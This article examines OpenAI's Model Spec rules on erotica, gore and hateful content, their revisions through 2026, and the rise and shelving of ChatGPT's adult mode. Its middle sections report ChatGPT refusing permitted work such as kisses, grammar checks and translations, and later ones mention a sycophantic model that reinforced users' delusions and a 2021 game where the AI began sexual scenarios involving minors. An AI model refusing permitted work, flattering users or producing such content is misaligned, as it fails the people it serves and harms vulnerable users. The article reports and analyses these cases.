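# OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec and the rules on erotica, gore and other sensitive content

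## What the February 2025 revision allowed and what it still forbade

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave, and the company trains its models towards it. The revision of 12 February 2025 replaced a general rule against "not safe for work" material with narrower rules that allowed erotica, gore, and extremist or hateful material only in some contexts. It kept one absolute ban, on sexual content involving minors, and mentioned a possible "grown-up mode". OpenAI announced a feature of that kind for ChatGPT in October 2025 and shelved the plan in March 2026.

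The Spec's rules are good evidence of what OpenAI wants but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT does on a given day. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that the company's deployed models did not yet fully match the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior", and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a post about tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec, calls it a "north star".

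### The chain of command

The February 2025 Model Spec ranked every rule it contained and every message a model received. The top rank was Platform. Neither users nor developers (the programmers and businesses that build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API) could override a Platform rule. Messages from OpenAI itself, called system messages, had the same rank. Next came Developer, then User, then Guideline, the rank for defaults that a user could override without saying so explicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asked for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifted the default against swearing. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs had no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gave them some.

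The model gathers every instruction that might apply to a request. It then discards any that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranking instruction, and any that a later message of equal rank has replaced. Suppose a developer runs an app for romance writers and tells the model to write sex scenes in full detail. In February 2025 the rule on erotica had Platform rank, which is above Developer rank, so the model had to ignore that instruction and follow the developer's other instructions.

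### From one rule to three classes

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, covered all such material in a single rule. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quoted the rule, under which the model was not to serve content that "would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting", which might include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated porn*, OpenAI added in a note that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts" in ChatGPT and the API, and that it wanted to learn more about what users and society expected.

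The office test was crude because it grouped swear words with sex scenes. The February 2025 revision split up this category. It put profanity under a Guideline, which almost any contextual cue can override, moved slurs to a rule on hateful content, and covered erotica and extreme gore in a separate rule.

That rule sits inside a wider scheme. OpenAI sorted disallowed content into three classes, which differ in what can lift the ban:

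- **Prohibited content** is material that the model must never produce in any context. Sexual content involving minors is the only entry.
- **Restricted content** includes dangerous instructions and private data about people. No purpose or setting lifts this ban. A historian who asks for a precise methamphetamine recipe should get the same refusal as anyone else, although the model may describe the drug in general terms. The one exception is for transforming text that the user has supplied.
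- **Sensitive content** includes erotica, gore, and extremist or hateful material. The model may produce it in suitable contexts, or when transforming text that the user has supplied.

In every class of content, if the model may not write something in plain English, it may not disguise it by writing it backwards, in cipher or in another language.

### What the rules on sensitive content covered

The rule on erotica and gore bans erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, and extreme gore in text, images and sound, except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user bluntly asks what happens physically during intercourse. The model should explain the physiology, and OpenAI marks it as a violation if the model refuses on the ground that the question is erotic.

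The rules on extremism and hate also depend on context, but the test is clearer. The model must not praise, endorse or aid violent extremist agendas, but it may discuss them critically or factually, for instance in news reporting, historical analysis or teaching. If a user asks what ISIS is, the model should give a factual account of the group and its killings. It should refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS, even with a disclaimer. Similarly, the model may refer to or depict hateful content about protected groups for critical, analytical or educational purposes, so long as the answer does not endorse or legitimise it.

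The rules on extremism and hate depend largely on the stance of the output, so a model can check whether its paragraph recommends ISIS. There is no obvious equivalent check for erotica, because an explicit scene is equally explicit whatever its author thinks of the characters. The erotica rule depends instead on whether the material is "appropriate", which leaves much more to the model's judgment.

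Under the exception for transformations, the model may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, format or correct the grammar of a text the user pastes in, even if it would not be allowed to write that text itself. The user must supply the text directly, not just a title or web address. The model may not add disallowed content or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that a translation does little to help someone who already has a text do harm with it, and that ordinary software can do many of these tasks. It also cites legitimate uses such as content moderation.

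In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply, although it would have to refuse if asked to find those numbers itself. By the same logic, a novelist could paste in an explicit chapter and ask the model to correct its grammar or translate it into German, but this exception for user-supplied text would not allow the model to write the next explicit page.

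### The ban that no context lifts

None of these allowances apply to sexual content involving minors. The ban covers both fiction and real cases, and the model must refuse even to translate or summarise such material when the user already has it. The model also may not justify the material, elaborate on it or suggest other ways to find it. OpenAI's example is a request for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher, for which the correct response in February 2025 was a bare refusal.

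OpenAI allowed non-graphic discussion in education, including sex education, and non-graphic personal accounts of harm, with the model keeping to a factual tone. A survivor can therefore mention childhood rape or abuse without the model shutting down the conversation. This allowance does not extend to sexual depiction.

### The note on a grown-up mode

In a comment for human readers next to the erotica rule, OpenAI said that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the May 2024 release, and that it was exploring how to let people generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, within its usage policies. The company promised a hard line against "sexual deepfakes and revenge porn", meaning fabricated sexual images of real people and intimate images shared without the subject's consent.

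In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was exploring *whether* it could offer such content responsibly, and by February 2025 it was exploring *how*. The new wording was a firmer signal of intent, but it gave no date and didn't describe a product. It also didn't change what a model should do, because OpenAI explains at the start of the document that such commentary does not directly instruct the model. The rule beside the note still banned erotica outside the listed contexts and still had Platform rank.

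### The train story and the gaps in the text

OpenAI's worked example is the best guide to how far the new rule went. In it, a user asks for "a steamy story about two people having sex in a train". The February text gives two compliant answers: a short refusal, and a story that builds sexual tension between two characters, Amira and Ryu, and continues without explicit detail. The same opening with an explicit continuation is a violation.

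This example is hard to reconcile with the rule it illustrates. A short story is creative writing, and the rule lists creative contexts among those that can lift the ban. The most likely explanation is that "where sensitive content is appropriate" means a creative purpose helps only when the explicit material suits its setting, as a brutal scene might in a war novel. A bare request for a sex story would then not qualify. But OpenAI did not spell out that test. None of its examples under the rule shows an acceptable explicit creative passage, and none deals with gore. A model that learned from this example would write sexual fiction that is suggestive but not explicit.

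The refusal is also odd, because elsewhere in the document OpenAI told the model never to refuse a request unless the chain of command required it. Nothing required a refusal here, since the model could write an acceptable non-explicit story, yet OpenAI counted both responses as compliant. Two users could therefore send the same request and only one might get a story.

OpenAI also complicates the rules in its passage on transformations, where it writes that there is no "good cause" exception for restricted or sensitive content. The model should not supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. Yet the ban on sensitive content is lifted in scientific and educational contexts. OpenAI probably meant that context decides whether material is disallowed in the first place, and that the "good cause" passage only stops a user from talking the model into adding disallowed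 material to a pasted text. Even on that reading, it is unclear whether the model should write fifty new hateful posts for a researcher who wants to test a moderation filter. The purpose is analytical, which is acceptable under one rule, but the researcher is asking for new disallowed material, which the other passage forbids even for research.

### What had changed by October 2025

Several of these provisions had changed by the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Some of the changes can be traced in the company's public log of updates, *Model Release Notes*.

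| Provision | 12 February 2025 | 27 October 2025 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the rule on erotica and gore | Platform | System | No earlier than 12 September 2025, when OpenAI made System a separate, lower rank |
| Rank of the ban on sexual content involving minors | Platform | Root | 12 September 2025, when OpenAI renamed Platform as Root |
| Contexts that lift the erotica ban | Scientific, historical, news, creative or other | Scientific, historical, news, artistic or other | Between the two editions; the September and October log entries do not mention it |
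| Compliant answers to the train request | A refusal, or a non-explicit story | A non-explicit story, with a line saying the model cannot write explicit content | Probably 12 September 2025, when OpenAI replaced its refusal style with "safe completion" |
| Compliant answer to the freshman-and-teacher request | A bare refusal | A refusal, with an offer of a story without sexual detail about the consequences | Probably 12 September 2025, for the same reason |
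| Comment on a grown-up mode | Present | Present, in the same words | No change |

"Safe completion" is OpenAI's term for declining the forbidden part of a request and helping with the rest where the model can. It removed the oddity of the train example, because a user who asked for the story should now always get one. The explicit version remained a violation. The change from "creative" to "artistic" may narrow what is allowed, since "artistic" can imply some merit in the work. OpenAI gave no reason for the change, and its practical effect is hard to see because the example has the same outcome.

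The change of rank matters more. In February, a Platform rule and a system message from OpenAI had equal authority, and the text did not make clear whether the company could allow erotica for some users by sending such a message. The rule that a later message of equal rank replaces an earlier instruction suggests that it could, but the model also had to default to inaction when two Platform principles conflicted, which suggests the opposite. The ranks also did not distinguish erotica between adults from sexual content involving minors.

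From September, OpenAI could change some of these rules through a system message. It put the rule on erotica and gore at the System level, where rules bind developers and users but OpenAI can change them in this way. It put the rules on extremist and hateful content at the Root level, along with the ban on sexual content involving minors. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains, and no message can override them. OpenAI explained that some rules need to vary with the product and with the user's characteristics, of which it named only age.

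This arrangement seems suited to an adult setting, whether or not OpenAI designed it for one. OpenAI could send a system message allowing erotica for accounts it believed belonged to adults, without changing the public text. No such message could override the ban on sexual content involving minors. Developers could not make the change themselves, so the romance-writing app would have to wait for OpenAI to offer the setting.

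Root rules would also limit what an adult setting could contain. On 27 October OpenAI added a Root section on respecting users' ties to the real world. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model, even when a user sees the model as a companion. An erotic conversation could comply with a relaxed erotica rule and still break this one.

One commitment in the October text seems to conflict with the inference. OpenAI promised that customisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products would never override any principle above Guideline rank, except where the law required it. A system message that lifts the erotica rule for adults looks like customisation, and OpenAI uses that word to explain what the System rank is for. The promise may cover only the preferences that users set for themselves. If it covers more, OpenAI would have had to rewrite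 the erotica rule before launching an adult mode in ChatGPT.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI updated the document twice more before its next large revision, adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and clarifying them in August 2026. No change to the rules on erotica for adults appears in the log for either update, though both included small edits that OpenAI did not itemise.

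The large revision came on 29 October 2026, with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style and began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

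The effect on sexual content is less clear. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, describes new guidance on matters such as memory, personalisation and oversight, and mentions no change to the rules on erotica or minors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally the same and the "red-line principles" unchanged. These principles are a short list of commitments that apply to every deployment of OpenAI's models. In the October 2025 edition, they rule out any use of the models for child abuse, including creating child sexual abuse material. The core of the ban on sexual content involving minors therefore very probably still stands, even if its wording has changed.

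It is unconfirmed whether the erotica rule and the comment on a grown-up mode survive in the text of 29 October 2026. The release note mentions neither, but that is weak evidence that they remain. The same note mentions adjustments to "some behavioral defaults" without listing them, and the September and October 2025 entries left out the switch from "creative" to "artistic". OpenAI had also warned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of the February 2025 revision, that it would not write a blog post for every update.

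## How the change was received, and the case for going further

OpenAI had been talking publicly about looser rules on sexual content for nine months before the February 2025 revision. When the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, Joanne Jang, who helped write it, told NPR that the company hoped to start a conversation about whether its products should always ban erotic text and nude images (Michigan Public, 2024). On 25 December 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed possible features with users online, and BGR's *Sam Altman Chats With Users And Reveals Possible New ChatGPT Features* quotes one of his posts: "definitely need some sort of 'grown up mode'".

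### Press coverage in February 2025

Most early coverage focused on politics and controversial topics and treated sex as a side issue. BGR's *ChatGPT AI will finally start covering controversial topics* (2025) told readers to expect fuller answers to sensitive questions, with the safety limits still in place. In *OpenAI to 'Uncensor' ChatGPT*, written for the business-communications trade, McCann (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced it would "uncensor" its models, though OpenAI's announcement did not use that word. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* gave the adult setting more prominence. It also repeated Jang's remark to The Verge that no model could have one set of behaviour standards that everyone in the world would love. If Jang is right, OpenAI has a reason to offer different people different settings, including a grown-up mode.

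Some reporters doubted the company's motives. heise online's *Model Specs* linked the new language to technology executives' efforts to get close to President Trump, and compared it with Mark Zuckerberg's promise of freer expression at Meta. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* pointed out that people who had accused OpenAI of political bias now had the power to punish it. OpenAI replied that it only wanted to give users more control. Politics may explain some of the text on controversial opinions, but it doesn't explain the erotica rule well, because OpenAI had raised the question of erotica in May 2024, before the presidential election, and permitting sex scenes doesn't address a complaint about political bias.

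The reports on erotica varied in accuracy. InsideHook, crediting Benji Edwards of Ars Technica, offered "encouraging news" to readers who wanted spicier conversations, and quoted OpenAI as saying it was still exploring how to allow them. OECD's *OpenAI loosens ChatGPT content rules with adult mode, reduces censorship* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reported that OpenAI had already introduced an "adult mode" and that ChatGPT could produce explicit sexual content when given context.

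No such mode existed. The broader claim that ChatGPT "can now write erotica" was about half right. OpenAI's rule was still a ban with exceptions, and an explicit version of its train story was still a violation. Someone who asked for a sex story could get suggestive fiction at most, and the model was also free to refuse. According to the OECD entry, users had also shared erotic scenes on social media. Any such scenes would show what the model sometimes did, but not what OpenAI had decided to permit.

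### The removal of the warning labels

A change to ChatGPT's interface in the same week added to the confusion. Until then, ChatGPT sometimes showed an orange box warning that a request might violate OpenAI's policies. Diario Digital's *OpenAI elimina advertencias naranjas en ChatGPT para mayor libertad* (2025) reported that Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, had announced the removal of many unnecessary warnings, and that Laurentia Romaniuk of the model-behaviour team had confirmed that the orange boxes were gone. According to Success, the boxes often appeared without good reason and users found them intrusive.

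Removing a label does not change what the model will write. A user whose borderline request used to get an answer with an orange box would now get the same answer without the box. OpenAI's policies still applied, and users still had to obey the law and avoid harming themselves or others. But the change could easily feel like a looser rule, particularly to someone who had just read that OpenAI was "uncensoring" ChatGPT.

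### The argument from intellectual freedom

OpenAI based the revision on a principle of intellectual freedom, which it defined in the announcement as the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". It held that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model would cause significant harm. The company reasoned that AI tools increasingly shape public discourse and that progress depends on a free exchange of information. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published in July, emphasizes learning. It argues that people come to ChatGPT mostly to learn, so ChatGPT should help them follow their own reasoning and make up their own minds.

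This is a good argument for answering questions about ISIS or about what happens during sex, but a much weaker one for writing erotica. Someone who asks for an explicit story is usually not trying to work out what to believe, and a refusal does not hide any facts from them. Only the word "create" in OpenAI's definition covers such a request, and whether the restriction is "arbitrary" is the point in dispute.

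### The argument from paternalism

The case for erotica rests more naturally on the claim that OpenAI should not decide what adults may read and write. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* that OpenAI had called the February change a move away from "AI paternalism". That phrase is not in OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI (2025) explained in the Model Spec that it preferred to make as many rules as possible Guidelines, which users can lift most easily, to "avoid being paternalistic". It also promised to impose Platform rules only when it believed them necessary for the broad range of people using its models.

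The erotica rule had Platform rank in February 2025, which lets an advocate of more freedom argue from OpenAI's own premises. A contextual cue is enough to lift the default against swearing, so OpenAI needs a reason to rank the rule on sex scenes between adults three levels higher. The obvious reason is age, because a thirteen-year-old could lift any default that an adult user can, and the request doesn't show the user's age. This is why so many people who wanted looser rules also asked for age verification.

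Jang made a related argument in March 2025, after OpenAI relaxed its policies for a new image generator. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025) quotes her view that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She said OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm, because it should be humble about how much it does not know. On this view, OpenAI has to show harm before it refuses, and users don't have to show a worthy purpose. By contrast, the February rule on erotica allowed the material only where the context made it appropriate.

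OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says that by September 2025 staff were describing this approach internally as "Treat our adult users like adults." The phrase meant extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or reducing anyone else's freedom. OpenAI said the model should not flirt much by default, but should do so if an adult asks. In a harder example, the model should not give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult write a story that depicts one. For teenagers, OpenAI ranked safety above privacy and freedom.

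### Who wanted more, and what they wanted

The exceptions in the February text already gave clinicians, historians and content moderators most of what they needed, though people arguing for looser rules often cite them. A doctor asking about sexual function, for example, doesn't need a grown-up mode. These professionals run into trouble when the model refuses something the rules allow, and better training would fix that without a policy change.

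Fiction writers had a stronger complaint about the policy itself, since OpenAI had not made clear when a creative purpose would justify an explicit passage. In the forum thread *Critiques on Moderation Policy for Fiction Writing*, one user asked for violence and injuries with realistic consequences, at the level mature audiences generally accept. The user suggested letting writers state their intended audience and tone, and moderating with both in mind. Other writers on OpenAI's forum wanted sex scenes for what they reveal about character. One, who did not write erotica, described real-life sex as messy, imperfect or awkward, and wanted help writing it that way.

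Some adults want erotica for its own sake. A post in the forum thread *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content* argues that the limits exclude people who seek intimacy through AI, particularly those who are lonely, unconventional or disabled, and that treating adults as infants imposes a moral view on them. The February text served this group least, because their reason for wanting erotica was not among the purposes OpenAI listed. The effects of sexual chat on the user also matter most for this group, and the argument from autonomy cannot establish what those effects are.

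### Complaints that the change was too small

Some commentators who welcomed the looser rules thought OpenAI should have loosened them further. In the train example, the user plainly wants an explicit scene, so the model did not break the rules by misreading the request. One proposal was to lower the rule on sensitive content to a Guideline, so that the model would not produce erotica unprompted but would write it for an adult who asked. Another complaint was that most of OpenAI's examples were easy cases, when readers needed hard ones to see where the limits were.

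The angriest criticism came from paying customers. Around October 2025, a user started a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. The user was developing a novel through role-play and reported that ChatGPT had helped with tasteful sex scenes until a few weeks earlier, but now either refused or used metaphors so vague that nobody could tell what was happening. The user asked for an optional adult mode with age verification, and the post received 111 likes.

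The title overstates the policy. The user quoted OpenAI as writing that "the assistant may generate explicit sexual content" in a historical, scientific or creative context. OpenAI's actual sentence begins with a prohibition, so a model that declined to write the explicit scene could have been following the rule.

Many of the replies are harder to dismiss because they describe refusals of material the rule never covered. One user's characters could no longer kiss or hug. Another user had to replace a deep kiss with two people pressing their foreheads together. A third could not get a scene of nuclear war. A fourth found that the filters blocked even grammar checks and translation, which OpenAI had told the model to perform on text supplied by the user. A crime novelist in the same thread, who paid $30 a month, could not continue a noir story because of its intimacy and violence.

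These accounts are unverified, mostly omit the prompts that failed, and come from people annoyed enough to post, so they cannot show how common the refusals were. But they agree closely on timing. Several users described a sudden change within the previous days or weeks, and one dated it to 4 October. The original poster suggested that the cause was the lawsuit that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed against OpenAI in August, and the teen-safety measures that followed.

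OpenAI's standing answer to such complaints is that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a caveat it gave in February and repeated in the 27 October edition. This would explain refusals by a model that had never fully learned the rule, but it doesn't explain well why a model would write a scene in September and refuse it in October. OpenAI also said in February that it might block some requests through separate systems outside the Model Spec, at least when users misuse the exception for pasted text. Some of the refusals may have come from such filters, with no change to the model's training.

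Futurism's *Delayed Climax* covered the forum complaint alongside news from DevDay 2025, OpenAI's developer conference. The Verge reported in its coverage of the event that the company planned to allow "mature apps" once its age-verification system was ready.

### Altman's announcement of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Altman confirmed part of what the users suspected, that at least some of the strictness was deliberate. In a post on X, which Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems.

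He promised that in the coming weeks users would be able to give ChatGPT more personality, so that it could act like a friend or respond in a very human way if they wanted. Around December, he said, OpenAI would also allow more kinds of content, "like erotica for verified adults".

He argued that OpenAI had imposed the restrictions because of mental-health risks, and could now safely relax them in most cases because it had new tools and had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He did not name the tools or give any figures. The argument supports the first promise better than the second, because recognising that a user is in crisis does not establish the user's age. Erotica also needed a working age check. Nolan reported that OpenAI planned a system to estimate whether a user was under 18. Users whose age was in doubt would get the under-18 version, and adults could prove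 their age to unlock the rest. OpenAI also told Nolan that the announcement built on the latest Model Spec and that limits on harmful uses such as deepfakes would remain.

The announcement seemed at odds with what Altman had told the video journalist Cleo Abram in August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, recalls that he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which might raise growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goals. The two positions are compatible if Altman objected to a character designed to keep people hooked, and OpenAI was now offering only to stop refusing adults who asked. Altman seemed to have that distinction in mind on 14 October, when he wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

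The reaction was so strong that Sam Altman posted again the next day. He wrote that the erotica point had attracted far more attention than he expected. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman scrambles to clear up his ChatGPT porn post* quotes his explanation that it was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". He also wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to the way society restricts R-rated films by age. The comparison works for who gets access but is weaker on effects, because a film is the same for every viewer, while ChatGPT writes for one person and responds to them.

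He also wrote, as Futurism reported, that "we are not loosening any policies related to mental health". He probably meant that the protections for people in crisis would stay while the limits on everyone loosened. Otherwise the statement would contradict his post from the previous day, which announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had adopted for mental-health reasons. In the same clarification, he promised that OpenAI would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently from others and keep putting teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

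Neither post made clear what "erotica" would include, and OpenAI had not defined the word in its rule either. One forum user asked ChatGPT about the December plans, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its maker's plans, but the user reasonably went on to ask what would count as erotica if explicit content was excluded.

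## The case against an adult mode, and why OpenAI shelved it

The feature OpenAI went on to develop was text-only. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, describes a mode in which adults could have lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not get explicit images, audio or video. An OpenAI spokeswoman called the output "smut rather than pornography". Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that the spokeswoman also said ChatGPT would encourage users to look for relationships in the real world. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* notes that the app's code called the project "Citron Mode" and limited it to verified users aged 18 and over. In February 2026 Android Authority had found signs of a setting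 called "Naughty chats".

Limiting adult mode to text avoided the danger that people would use it to undress others in photographs, as users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had done. Several outlets cite the Grok scandal as background to OpenAI's caution. But most of the opposition to adult mode concerned the conversations themselves, which the text-only limit did not address.

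### Minors would get in

OpenAI wants teenagers to use ChatGPT, and many already use it for homework, so it can't turn away everyone under 18, as a pornography site can try to do. It would have to tell teenagers apart from adults within a single product. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led the team that writes OpenAI's usage rules, reportedly warned colleagues that keeping teenagers away from adult material would be far harder than executives seemed to believe. OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being thought minors would inevitably get around the protections.

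The investor Mark Cuban made a more commercial version of the argument. He predicted that the plan would "backfire. Hard" because parents and schools would lose trust in OpenAI (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). That could happen even with a fairly good age check, since a headteacher who doubts the check can ban ChatGPT without knowing how many pupils have got past it.

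OpenAI replied that its age-prediction system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof. It thereby accepted the advisers' point that some minors would get in. At one stage, the system reportedly mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. The remaining dispute is over how many minors OpenAI should let through for the sake of adults' freedom. Meeting industry standards doesn't settle that, because the harm from a mistake depends on what the misclassified teenager can reach.

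### Erotic chat could deepen dependence

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers, including specialists in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. A few hours later, in a post on X, Altman promised to allow erotica. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned his employees, and the timing caused frustration inside the company.

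OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, and all eight members reportedly objected. (The Decoder writes that they "voted", while Engadget writes only that their warning was unanimous, so there may have been no formal vote.) They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

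The reasoning behind the phrase that made headlines is fairly sober. A chatbot adapts to the user's mood and is available at any hour. If sexual attention strengthens the attachment that some people already form to ChatGPT, the effect will probably be greatest for isolated users, who have the most reason to come back. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees had listed related risks: compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the displacement of real social and romantic relationships.

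The day after Altman's post, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025), an American anti-pornography group, called on OpenAI to reverse the plan. It described sexualised chatbots as data-harvesting tools built to maximise engagement. It also warned of "distorted expectations of real relationships" in users who feel loved by an algorithm, as quoted in Crossmap's *Erotica's addition to ChatGPT draws concerns over mental health risks*. NCOSE would presumably object to explicit material in any medium. The council's objection carries more weight here because it is specific to chatbots and because OpenAI chose the council's members for their expertise on this question.

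OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite the members' concerns, and their objections did not change the plan. It was within its rights, having written on the page introducing the members that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". In defence of the plan, OpenAI could point to the promised nudges towards real-world relationships and to the Model Spec's rule against fostering emotional reliance.

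### Moderation would fail at ChatGPT's scale

OpenAI had dealt with erotic uses of its models before. Steven Adler, who led product safety at the company in the spring of 2021, later described what happened in a New York Times opinion piece, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. A prominent customer ran a text role-playing game on OpenAI's models, and players' stories kept turning into sexual fantasies, some of them involving children or violent abduction. These were started sometimes by the player and sometimes by the AI. One analysis classed more than 30 percent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models altogether.

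Five years later, the models were much better, but OpenAI's engineers apparently ran into a similar problem. They had to get models trained to avoid sexual content to write it reliably. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), when the engineers used datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. The company also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material.

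The Model Spec separates erotica between adults from sexual content involving minors, but training a model to respect that boundary is another matter, since the material on either side of it shares most of its vocabulary and many of its situations. And small failure rates add up. If ChatGPT held a million erotic conversations a day and went wrong in one out of ten thousand, it would produce a hundred forbidden scenes daily. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.)

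Beiermeister had reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content were not strong enough. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. According to Futurism, the company tied the dismissal to an allegation of sex discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", and told The Wall Street Journal that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". The advocacy group Demand Progress presented the dismissal as punishment for a safety warning. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'* only called the timing a red flag.

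Public information isn't enough to establish why OpenAI fired her. Her warning can be judged separately, and later accounts of trouble with filtering suggest that she was right to worry. OpenAI's reported statements address her dismissal but not the filters.

### OpenAI had not shown that its safeguards worked

Adler's main complaint was that Altman had offered little evidence that OpenAI had mitigated the mental-health risks. According to Adler, the 2021 ban had less to do with erotica itself than with how intensely users became attached to chatbots, and OpenAI lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely. If the company now had the tools, he wrote, "it should prove it".

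Adler's distrust stemmed from an episode in spring 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, although Adler estimates that such a test needs less than $10 of computing power. He asked for regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish comparable data on other kinds of harm.

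OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October, describes work with more than 170 mental-health experts and reports a 65 to 80 percent cut in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. OpenAI also released figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. Adler called this a small step because, without earlier figures for comparison, no one could tell whether users were any better off.

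Both can be right. The percentages are evidence that the newer model answers a distressed person better, judged by OpenAI's own standard, but they don't show whether fewer people end up in distress, which is what Adler wanted to know. They also provide little evidence of how safely the model would handle erotic role-play, since it was still refusing to engage in it. OpenAI published the percentages 13 days after Altman had declared the problem mitigated.

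This objection is harder to answer than the others because it doesn't depend on erotic chat being harmful. Joanne Jang of OpenAI had argued that the company should show that something is harmful before refusing it, while Adler wanted the company to show that it is safe before allowing it, at least for a product with a record of going wrong with vulnerable people. Much of the disagreement about adult mode is over which of them is right about the burden of proof. Adler had written only that laws may be needed. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, went further in *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough*, arguing that voluntary promises are not enough and that legislation is necessary.

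### From December 2025 to an indefinite hold

Altman had aimed to launch adult mode in December 2025. That month Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. She wanted to improve age prediction first, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT 'adult mode' in early 2026* (2025). OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction tool in January.

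In early March the company postponed the launch again, without setting a new date. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* lists the examples given: improvements to intelligence and personality, personalisation, and a more proactive ChatGPT. OpenAI still intended to release the feature, and later that month The Wall Street Journal's sources thought the launch might be about a month away.

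The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely; outlets date the report to either 25 or 26 March. OpenAI confirmed the hold to the newspaper, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

### The stated reason and the reported ones

According to The Next Web, OpenAI said publicly that it wanted to do long-term research on how explicit chats and emotional attachment affect people before deciding about the product. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company cited the lack of hard data on those effects. This is close to what Adler and the council had been telling the company.

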